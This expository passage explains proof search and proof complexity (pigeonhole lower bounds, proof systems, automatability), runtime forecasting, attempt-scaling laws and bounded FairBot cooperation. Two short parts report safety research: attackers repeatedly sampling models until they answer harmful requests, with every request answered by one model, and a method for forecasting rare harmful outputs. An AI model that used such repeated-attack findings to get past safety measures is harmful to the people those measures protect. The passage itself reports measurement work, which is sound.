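If each start succeeds independently with probability p, two starts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Doubling the number of repair rounds per start is better than doubling the number of starts only if it raises the success rate of a single start above this value. The rate would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.75, for example, or from 0.05 to more than 0.0975, which is almost double. Extra repair therefore has to improve the success rate by a larger proportion on hard problems than on easy ones.

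The results fit this pattern. On four of the five benchmarks, 16 rounds, the largest number tested, worked best with medium and large budgets. On PutnamBench, the hardest, the larger OProver model solved 11.3 per cent of problems with 8 rounds and 10.7 per cent with 16, using a budget of 256 attempts. The difference is only about four problems out of 672, which is weak evidence for choosing 8 rounds over 16. The comparison also counts every attempt equally, although a repair may take more compute than a fresh start because the model has to process the previous proof and its error messages.

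## Recognising problems that have no short proof

Better guidance and a better division of the budget help only if some proof is short enough to write out within the budget. Whether one exists depends on the proof system, the fixed set of inference rules that the program uses. In some proof systems, certain simple statements have only enormously long proofs. Even a program that always chose the right step would run out of time on them, because it would have to write out every step.

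A search can fail because it is poorly guided or because every proof of the statement in its proof system is too long. Better heuristics can fix poor guidance, but when every proof is too long, the search needs a different proof system or a different way of stating the problem.

### The pigeonhole principle

The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To prove this by refutation, we write clauses claiming that they can. Let In(p, h) mean that pigeon p is in hole h. Three pigeons and two holes give nine clauses:

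1. In(1, 1) or In(1, 2)
2. In(2, 1) or In(2, 2)
3. In(3, 1) or In(3, 2)
4. not In(1, 1) or not In(2, 1)
5. not In(1, 1) or not In(3, 1)
6. not In(2, 1) or not In(3, 1)
7. not In(1, 2) or not In(2, 2)
8. not In(1, 2) or not In(3, 2)
9. not In(2, 2) or not In(3, 2)

The first three clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and the other six forbid two pigeons from sharing one. In general, n + 1 pigeons and n holes give n + 1 clauses of the first kind, and one clause of the second kind for each hole and each pair of pigeons. There are n(n + 1)/2 pairs, so the total is (n + 1) + n²(n + 1)/2 clauses.

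| Holes | Basic statements | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 110 | 561 |
| 20 | 420 | 4,221 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 505,101 |

The input grows as the cube of n, but Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial in the input size bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutation. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state the result as a lower bound of 2ᵟⁿ steps, for some fixed δ above zero and all large enough n.

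### Why every refutation is long

Nordström and de Rezende explain the theorem with a game that Pavel Pudlák devised. A defendant claims that the pigeons fit. A prosecutor asks questions of the form "Is pigeon i in hole j?", notes the answers, and may discard notes at any time. The prosecutor wins once the notes put two pigeons in one hole or exclude a pigeon from every hole. The prosecutor plays from a book with one page for each set of notes that can arise, and each page gives the next question to ask or the notes to discard.

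Any resolution refutation gives such a book. The prosecutor starts at the empty clause and works backwards. If a clause came from cancelling In(i, j), the prosecutor asks whether pigeon i is in hole j, moves to the parent clause that the answer makes false, and discards any notes no longer needed. The prosecutor eventually reaches a starting clause, and the notes that make it false are a winning set. Each clause takes up at most two pages, so a short refutation would give a thin book.

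The defendant can force the book to be thick by playing as follows:

1. Before the game, assign n/4 randomly chosen pigeons to n/4 randomly chosen holes, without telling the prosecutor.
2. Answer "yes" if the question matches an assignment and "no" otherwise.
3. When the notes exclude an unassigned pigeon from n/2 holes, assign it to a free hole that they still allow. Cancel this assignment if the prosecutor later discards enough of those notes.

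The prosecutor cannot win until step 3 fails, which happens when no free hole is left. At that point, other pigeons occupy all n/2 holes that the notes still allow. Step 1 placed at most n/4 of those pigeons, so step 3 placed at least n/4. For each pigeon placed in step 3, the notes either name its hole or exclude it from at least n/2 holes. Every game therefore reaches a page with detailed notes on at least n/4 pigeons.

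A random initial assignment includes about n/16 of the n/4 pigeons on such a page, and each of these has at most a two-thirds chance of landing in a hole that the page allows. The chance that the page fits the assignment therefore shrinks exponentially with n. Since every initial assignment leads to some such page, the number of pages and the length of the refutation must grow exponentially.

### Long clauses and long proofs

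The width of a refutation is the number of alternatives in its longest clause. Suppose a problem has m basic statements, its starting clauses have at most k alternatives each, and every refutation has width at least w. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved that every refutation then has length at least 2 to the power c(w − k)²/m, for some constant c. According to *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019), almost all known lower bounds on the length of resolution refutations follow from this relation.

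The lower bound on refutation length from width is not useful for the standard pigeonhole clauses with n holes, because the number of variables, m, is about n² and some of the starting clauses already contain n alternatives. Allowing each pigeon only a few holes makes m proportional to n. Any refutation of the full problem becomes a refutation of this restricted problem, no longer than the original, when the variables for the forbidden placements are set to false. With a suitable choice of holes, refuting the restricted problem requires width proportional to n, so refutations of both problems must have length exponential in n.

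Conversely, a small width guarantees a fairly short refutation, because there are fewer than (3m)ʷ clauses of width w or less. A program can derive everything of width 3, then everything of width 4, and so on, much as iterative deepening raises a depth limit.

However, a problem can have a short refutation even if every refutation needs large width. The principle that every finite ordered set has a smallest element has resolution refutations whose length is proportional to the size of the input, but their width must grow as the cube root of that size, even after long starting clauses are split into clauses of three literals. A prover with a fixed literal bound, which limits width, would miss all these short refutations once the problem was large enough.

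### How new definitions shorten the proof

Extended resolution is resolution with one more rule, which lets the program introduce a new statement and define it in terms of existing ones. In the 1970s Stephen Cook used this rule to refute the pigeonhole clauses in about n⁴ steps. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, describe the construction. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon left. The new statements describe the result:

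In′(p, h) means In(p, h), or both In(p, last hole) and In(last pigeon, h).

From these definitions and the original clauses, resolution derives the same kind of clauses for n pigeons and n − 1 holes in a number of steps proportional to n³. Repeating this reduces the problem to two pigeons and one hole, where the contradiction is immediate. Grosof and colleagues wrote the intermediate clauses more compactly and reduced the total to about 2.5n³ clauses, or about 2.5 million for 100 holes.

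Other proof systems don't need new definitions. Cutting planes works with inequalities, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Every pigeon is in at least one hole, so the inequalities for the pigeons add up to at least n + 1. Every hole holds at most one pigeon, so those for the holes add up to at most n. Frege systems, the usual textbook systems for propositional logic, allow any formula as a step. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) showed that they can prove the principle efficiently.

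| Proof system | What a step can contain | Length of pigeonhole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | exponential |
| Constant-depth Frege | formulas with a fixed limit on alternations of "and" and "or" | exponential |
| Cutting planes | a linear inequality | polynomial |
| Frege | any formulas | polynomial |
| Extended resolution | a clause, which may use newly defined statements | polynomial |

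A lower bound on proof length therefore holds only for a particular proof system. Nobody has found a family of propositional statements that provably lacks short proofs in every system. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that every system has some family without short proofs exactly when NP differs from coNP, a major conjecture in complexity theory. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) notes that no known technique for proving lower bounds works even for Frege systems.

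The choice of proof system also affects how to interpret a benchmark result. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (Krajíček, 2021) describes a program that checks whether its input is a set of pigeonhole clauses. If so, it writes out the known extended resolution proof; otherwise, it runs an ordinary resolution search. The program is exponentially faster than that search on pigeonhole problems but no better on other problems.

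### Why satisfiability solvers still succeed

A satisfiability solver takes clauses without variables for objects and looks for a way to make them all true. The leading design, conflict-driven clause learning, works like this:

1. Pick a basic statement and set it to true or false.
2. Set everything that this forces. If all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the last must be true.
3. If some clause has become false, resolve the clauses responsible to get a new clause that rules out this combination. Keep it and undo the choices that led to the conflict.
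4. From time to time, restart with different choices but keep the new clauses.

Suppose the clauses include "not a or b", "not b or c" and "not b or not c". Setting a to true forces b and then c to be true, which makes the third clause false. Resolving the second and third clauses gives "not b". The solver keeps this new clause and never sets b to true again.

A solver derives every new clause by resolution, so when it finds the input contradictory, it has in effect built a resolution refutation. Haken's theorem therefore applies however good the solver's heuristics are. Grosof and colleagues report that the leading solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat need exponential time on the pigeonhole clauses.

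Yet such solvers routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands or millions of basic statements. Haken's theorem is about one family of problems, and many problems from hardware and software verification seem to be large but easy. Researchers have proved that a solver needs only polynomial time in the length of the shortest resolution refutation if it always makes the right choices, restarts often and never deletes a clause it has learned. But real solvers choose by heuristics and delete most learned clauses. Buss and Nordström acknowledge that there is still no good theoretical explanation of why these problems stay easy after translation into clauses.

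The lower bounds also barely apply to satisfiable problems, because a solver might give every statement the right truth value on its first pass and have nothing to refute.

Memory limits can rule out short refutations. Buss and Nordström describe specially constructed formulas of size n that have refutations of length proportional to n. Other refutations of the same formulas need only about n/log n clauses in memory at once. But when memory is below a threshold also proportional to n/log n, every refutation is exponentially long. A solver with too little memory for the short refutation may therefore gain almost nothing from extra time.

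Adding Cook's rule to a solver would allow much shorter proofs, but nobody has a good heuristic for choosing which definitions to introduce. Solvers also have difficulty using the new statements once they are added. Satisfaction-driven clause learning found pigeonhole refutations close to the best polynomial size without any new definitions, but took exponential time to find them.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

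A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the problem plus the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Most researchers think P ≠ NP, which means that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

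Their proof turns any set of clauses F into a new set claiming that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. There are two cases:

- If F is satisfiable, the claim is false and has a short refutation. An assignment that makes F true makes at least one alternative true in every clause derived from F. Going through the supposed refutation line by line, one finds a true alternative each time, until the empty clause at the end has none.
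- If F is contradictory, every resolution refutation of the claim is exponentially long.

An efficient algorithm for finding short refutations would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. For a new set of size 10,000, the shortest refutation has roughly 10,000 steps if F is satisfiable and more than 10³⁰ if it is not, ignoring small corrections to the exponents. Atserias and Müller had to use a modified form of the claim. Garlík proved in *Resolution Lower Bounds for Refutation Statements* (2019) that the more natural form also has an exponential lower bound.

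This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular short proof is hard to find. Krajíček gives a measure for individual problems, based on programs that print a proof of a statement when given the statement. A program's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, and i is the lowest score of any such program. Every search algorithm needs time of at least about 2ⁱ, up to a factor that depends on the algorithm, and a version of Levin's universal search needs at most 2ᶜⁱ for some constant c. A short proof takes a long time to find if no short, fast program can produce it from the statement.

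Arteche, Atserias and colleagues asked in *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) whether someone could find one of the short refutations in the first case without solving F. They showed that this is impossible in resolution by giving a polynomial-time algorithm that extracts a satisfying assignment for F from any short refutation of the claim. In Extended Frege, which is equivalent to extended resolution, the assignment can be hard to recover from such a refutation, and deciding from the refutation whether F is satisfiable is NP-complete. The method of Atserias and Müller therefore can't show that Extended Frege is hard to automate.

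The 2025 paper also shows that a problem's difficulty can be impossible to prove. For any sufficiently strong theory, including the standard axioms of set theory, the paper constructs contradictory sets of clauses that need exponentially long resolution refutations. The theory cannot prove even that the length of these refutations grows faster than a quadratic function.

*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, November 2026) extended the hardness result to much weaker systems, starting with depth-2 Frege, so the basic method fails for these systems too. The reduction takes slightly more than polynomial time. It remains open whether these systems are NP-hard to automate on sets of clauses. The paper also gives a version of the extraction algorithm for resolution that examines all the clauses of a refutation in parallel.

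### No computable bound in first-order logic

In propositional logic, the number of variables puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. A contradictory set of clauses with n variables always has a resolution refutation of at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 clauses, which can be built by trying both truth values for each variable in turn.

First-order logic has no such limit that a program could calculate. Suppose there were a computable function B such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most B(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement was provable:

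1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate B(n).
2. List every string of up to B(n) symbols.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of the statement. If none is, the statement is unprovable.

No computable function B(n) bounds the length of the shortest proof of every provable first-order statement of n symbols. If one did, a program could decide whether a statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that length, and Church and Turing proved that no program can decide this. Even if B(n) is a tower of n 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), there are infinitely many n for which some provable statement of n symbols has no proof within the bound. The argument applies to any complete proof system whose proofs a program can check, so switching systems cannot remove the problem.

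### What stronger axioms can save

Extra axioms can shorten particular proofs enormously. In 1936, Kurt Gödel announced a result of this kind comparing a system of arithmetic with a stronger one that can also quantify over sets of the first system's objects. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements provable in both systems whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one.

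In a related example, the saving comes from adding an axiom that the theory is consistent. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had such a proof, T would also prove the negation of G, because checking the proof is a finite computation that can be carried out in T. T is consistent, so G has no proof that short and is therefore true. G can still be proved in T by checking every shorter string, but the proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom "T is consistent", this argument becomes a short formal proof of G.

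George Boolos published a less artificial example in 1987. It starts from the premises that some property holds of 1 and that if it holds of x, it holds of the next number. The conclusion is that the property holds of f(5, 5), where f is a function that grows extremely fast. A first-order proof from Boolos's premises would need far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof that can quantify over properties takes about a page, because it can use induction instead of working up to f(5, 5).

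A result proved with a new axiom depends on that axiom, while a new definition or a proved lemma adds no assumption.

### When to change the representation

The easiest test is to run small versions of the problem and record proof lengths and search times. If search time rises steeply but the proofs stay short, the search needs better guidance. If the proofs also lengthen by a constant factor each time the problem size n grows by one, the proof system may have no short proofs for the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prover may be finding needlessly long proofs.

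Comparing runs with different random choices also helps. If every refutation is long, no run can finish quickly, so one fast run shows that the instance has a short proof. Repeated slow runs could mean either that no short proof exists or that the search failed to find one.

Another warning sign is a simple human argument that relies on counting, or on whether a total is odd or even. Resolution handles both badly. For example, adding up the number of edges at each point of a network always gives an even total, because every edge has two ends. Clauses that contradict this can require resolution refutations exponential in the size of the input. Solvers that work with equations or inequalities may suit such problems better.

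Switching to another proof system usually has to happen before the problem is turned into clauses. The solvers Sat4j and RoundingSat, which reason with inequalities, solve pigeonhole problems very efficiently when the input consists of inequalities. They take exponential time when the same problems are given as clauses, because their rules then produce nothing beyond resolution. Even with the right input, a short proof in the new system may be hard to find. In experiments that Buss and Nordström cite, these solvers performed poorly on some problems that have short cutting-planes proofs.

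In first-order logic, a common sign that a problem has no short proof is that the prover keeps deriving similar facts about ever larger terms, such as Even(0), Even(2), Even(4) and so on. If the goal concerns a very large term or all numbers, the prover probably needs an induction axiom or a general lemma.

For some problems, changing the proof system seems unlikely to help. Large, contradictory random sets of clauses of equal length almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. Researchers generally expect these sets to have no short refutations in Frege systems or extended resolution either.

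## Forecasting cost and success from earlier runs

A simple way to forecast how a program will do on a large problem is to solve small versions of it and extrapolate. Records of many earlier runs allow better forecasts. They make it fairly easy to predict how many problems in a large collection a program will solve. Predicting how long one new problem from that collection will take is harder, and even a good estimate can be wrong by a factor of three. The records may not help at all if they don't cover that kind of problem or program.

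### Predicting running time from a problem's features

In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) trained statistical models to predict how long a solver would take on problems outside the training data. They described each satisfiability problem by 138 numbers, called features. The simplest are the numbers of variables (basic statements) and clauses. Others measure how the variables are connected, or count the clauses a solver learns in two seconds. One estimates the size of the search tree, which Knuth's random descents also estimate.

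The models predict the logarithm of the running time because running times vary so widely. The solver Minisat's times varied by almost six orders of magnitude on a mixture of problems from solver competitions. The best model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its typical error was 0.47 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three.

The table shows the model's typical error on three other sets of problems, first with only the numbers of variables and clauses as inputs, then with all the features.

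| Problems | Average run | Error, size only | Error, all features | Time to compute all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 1,146 s | factor of 8.7 | factor of 3.3 | 231 s |
| Hardware verification | 834 s | factor of 12.6 | factor of 1.5 | 136 s |
| Software verification | 0.89 s | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.2 | 59 s |

The forecasts for software verification are very accurate but useless for planning a single run, because computing the features takes about 66 times as long as running the solver. On the industrial problems, a quicker set of features took 24 seconds to compute and gave an error of 3.7, nearly as low as the full set's.

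Even a rough forecast can be good enough for choosing between solvers. SATzilla, a program that predicts how long each solver will take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time, won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 satisfiability competitions. Its predictions at the time tended to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that reached an hour and, in these tests, counted it as having taken exactly an hour. A problem that would take 61 minutes and one that would take a century therefore have the same recorded time in the training data. The model can learn to recognise problems that will probably time out, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it can predict how much longer they would take.

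The predictions were also less accurate on varied collections. On a diverse set of optimisation problems, the random forest's typical error for the commercial solver Gurobi was a factor of about 15. For another solver, CPLEX, one of the simpler methods had a typical error of 270 million orders of magnitude because it made absurd predictions for a few unusual problems, while the random forest's error on the same data was a factor of 4.4. All these tests used new problems from the same collections as the training data, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on problems from other collections. If a randomised solver has heavy-tailed running times, even a perfect description of the problem would not predict how long a single run will take.

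### The hard region in random satisfiability

In random 3-satisfiability, an artificial family of problems, the ratio of clauses to variables is a good predictor of whether a problem has a solution and how hard it is to solve. Each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. Nearly all large problems with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable have a solution, and nearly all with more are contradictory. The change becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows, and the hardest problems for typical solvers are close to this threshold.

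When a formula has few clauses per variable, many assignments satisfy it and a solver soon finds one. When it has many, a few choices usually produce a contradiction, so the solver can abandon each branch early. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver often has to go deep into a branch before it reaches a contradiction.

A simple calculation of the threshold gives the wrong answer. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so with n variables and m clauses the average number of solutions is

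2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

The average number of solutions falls below 1 when the ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, exceeds about 5.19, well above 4.27. At a ratio of 4.27, problems with 200 variables and 854 clauses have about 48 billion solutions on average, although a large share have none. The average is high because a minority of the problems have huge numbers of solutions. Averages over language-model attempts can mislead in a similar way.

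The ratio of clauses to variables describes how hard random problems are as a group. On a set of random competition problems, Hutter and colleagues' forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 6.6 when the model used only the numbers of variables and clauses, and by a factor of 2.4 when it also used the quickly computed features. For problems that aren't random, the ratio can be a very poor guide to difficulty. The pigeonhole clauses for 20 holes have about ten clauses per variable, which would put them far beyond the hard region, yet every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole family is exponentially long.

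### Repeated attempts at one problem and at many

Suppose a language model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.1, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, from 35 per cent after 10 to 12 per cent after 20 and 1.5 per cent after 40.

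Averages over many problems improve much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at mathematical problems. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts was close to a × k⁻ᵇ, where the constants a and b depended on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems are solved, this quantity is nearly the same as the share still unsolved, so if b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve that share.

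In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how the failure rate can fall exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem, but as a power law when averaged over many problems. Each problem has its own probability p of being solved in one attempt, and the easy ones tend to be solved first. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with p below about 1/k, so the average failure rate depends on how many problems have such a small p.

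In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is exactly 1/(k + 1), so about 9 per cent of problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts and about 1 per cent after 100. By comparison, a problem with p = 0.1 has only about a 0.003 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts. More generally, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild assumptions.

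Their data fit this account. Success on each of 128 mathematical problems improved exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The same happened with 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly tried to get models to answer. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attackers' average success rate rose faster than any power law. They got it to answer every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average.

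### Ten attempts and ten thousand

Small samples are a poor guide to the problems with a tiny p. Take three collections of 100 problems. In each, the model solves 50 of the problems half the time. The other 50 are impossible for it in the first collection. In the second it solves each of them once in 1,000 attempts on average, and in the third once in 100,000. The expected numbers solved are these:

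| Attempts per problem | Hard half impossible | Hard half 1 in 1,000 | Hard half 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 81.6 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 54.8 |

All three curves level off at about 50 after ten attempts per problem, but the 50 hard problems in the second collection can still be solved with more attempts. Ten attempts at each make 500 in total, and there is a 61 per cent chance that all 500 fail.

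Ten failures on a single problem are even weaker evidence. A model with a 26 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. It takes about 10,000 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast average success with less compute. They count the successes on each problem, fit a distribution of p to the counts, and calculate what it implies for larger k. The usual method, which extends the curve of average success, had about ten times the relative error on artificial data with a known exponent. It would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to be as accurate.

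The saving depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The counts show how many problems had no successes, but not whether their true p is one in a thousand or zero. The fitted curve provides an estimate based on the assumption that the hardest problems continue the pattern of the easier ones. That assumption fails for the three collections above, so the method could not reliably tell them apart after ten attempts.

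### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they test for harmful behaviour, because a test may contain a thousand requests while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk in a large deployment from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to produce the behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears during the test.

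They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10 per cent. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but its measured probabilities would still point to a serious risk at 100,000.

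Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. To measure very small probabilities with little compute, they mostly chose a specific harmful output in advance and calculated how likely the model was to write it. When they used 900 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

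The forecasts assume that users' requests resemble those in the test, and one unusual request among the top ten can shift the result. The method is harder to apply to proof search because Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of an output they had already written down, which is impossible for a proof that hasn't been found.

### How measured ability changes with the budget

Moalla and colleagues varied h1's spending limit for each problem rather than the number of attempts, because attempts differ so much in size. One of their tests used 100 research conjectures, written in Lean, that mathematicians had already settled.

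| Model | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

A test of DeepSeek that stopped at $0.30 would have left 50 problems unsolved, at least 14 of which the same model could solve for less than $5. Across all of h1's tests, the longest successful attempts included one that took 1,123 rounds of summarising and continuing, and another that ran for 95 hours. An evaluation with a shorter limit would have recorded these attempts as failures.

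Both models that were run at two budgets had about a quarter fewer failures for each tenfold increase in budget. DeepSeek's unsolved problems fell from 50 to 36 with 16 times the money, and Gemini's from 34 to 27 with six times. If that rate continued, halving the failures would take a few hundred times as much money. But two points per model are very little to extrapolate from, and one long attempt is not equivalent to a series of independent ones.

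Changing the model had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini's 66 at about a third of the cost and went on to solve 78. On FATE-X, the set of advanced algebra problems, it solved 90 at $38 per problem, while Gemini solved 81 at $113. A score at a small budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and it is even less useful for predicting how the next model will perform.

### When the method changes

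Forecasts about open problems often start from base rates, the frequencies of past events. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.7% of open conjectures would be proved each year. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure.

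In 2026 that rate stopped being useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, mostly during a wave of results from AI. The previous record was four in a year. If problems were resolved independently at that record rate, the chance of 32 or more in six months would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so luck can't explain the increase. The old rate measured what human mathematicians achieved with the methods they had, and it no longer applied once the methods changed.

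Expert judgement was no more accurate. According to Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's model Claude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

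Even a recent solution rate can include more than new solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. For some of them, someone had only rediscovered or verified an older solution.

The same break can happen on a fixed benchmark. *OProver* solved 11.3 per cent of PutnamBench with 32 attempts per problem and almost the same share with 256. Extrapolating that curve would not have predicted that h1, with a different model and a different way of working, would solve 670 of the 672 problems later the same year.

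Forecasters can try to allow for better models by extrapolating the rate of improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that each model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Asher and colleagues fitted a curve to the record-setting models and found that this length doubled every 112 days, while METR's own estimate, for all models since 2023, is about 129 days. These rates imply growth by factors of 9.6 and 7.1 over one year, and about 880 and 360 over three years, so a small difference in the estimated doubling time matters more in longer forecasts.

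The newest base rate for AI on open problems comes from OpenAI, which in October 2026 released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, or 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that about 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6 per cent. They also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, so the rate evidently depends on which problems the company includes and how it runs the model.

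The cost is equally hard to forecast for new problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the total including failures would be about 32 hours per result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. Without that data, outsiders can't train a model like Hutter's to estimate whether a new problem is more like the 372 successes or the 3,600 failures.

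## Acting when the proof search has to stop

A program with a deadline has to act even if its search has neither proved nor disproved the statement in question. It can follow a default fixed in advance, or estimate how likely the statement is to be true and act on that estimate. Theorists have studied both approaches, mostly for idealised programs with far more compute than any real one.

### Programs that search for proofs about each other

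The best-studied case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, each of which cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) sets the payoffs at 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

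Now suppose each player is a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by switching to another program. But if one copy contains an extra comment, the code no longer matches and both defect.

A program called FairBot looks for a proof instead:

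1. Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with this program.
2. If the search finds one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate in return.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, the mirror program cooperates if the proof-length limit k is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, and defects if k is a billion.

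Two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough and, by the same reasoning, two mirror programs defect. The FairBot result is harder to see because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on a proof about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, around 95 per cent expected both searches to run out without finding a proof.

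| Program | Default if the search fails | Two copies, large k |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | defect | both cooperate |
| Mirror image | cooperate | both defect |

### Why two FairBots cooperate

The explanation starts from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it also proves P.

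The system can prove the condition "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself, even though one would hope that everything with a proof is true. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then the condition amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

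Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The proof system can prove from their code that if P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P.

That argument needs unlimited searches. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which applies to FairBot like this:

1. Construct a statement T that refers to itself: "If T has a proof of at most g characters, both FairBots cooperate." The limit g grows with k, but more slowly, for example as the square root of k log k.
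2. Suppose T has a proof that short. Checking that proof is a routine computation, so a somewhat longer proof shows that T has one.
3. Combining T with the fact that it has a short proof gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate. For large k, this combined proof has fewer than k characters.
4. Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if T has a proof of at most g characters, both FairBots cooperate. That is exactly what T states, so they prove T.
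6. This proof of T covers all large values of k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one value adds only the characters needed to write the number k, roughly log k. For large k, the total is below g.
7. T is therefore true and has a proof of at most g characters, so both FairBots cooperate.

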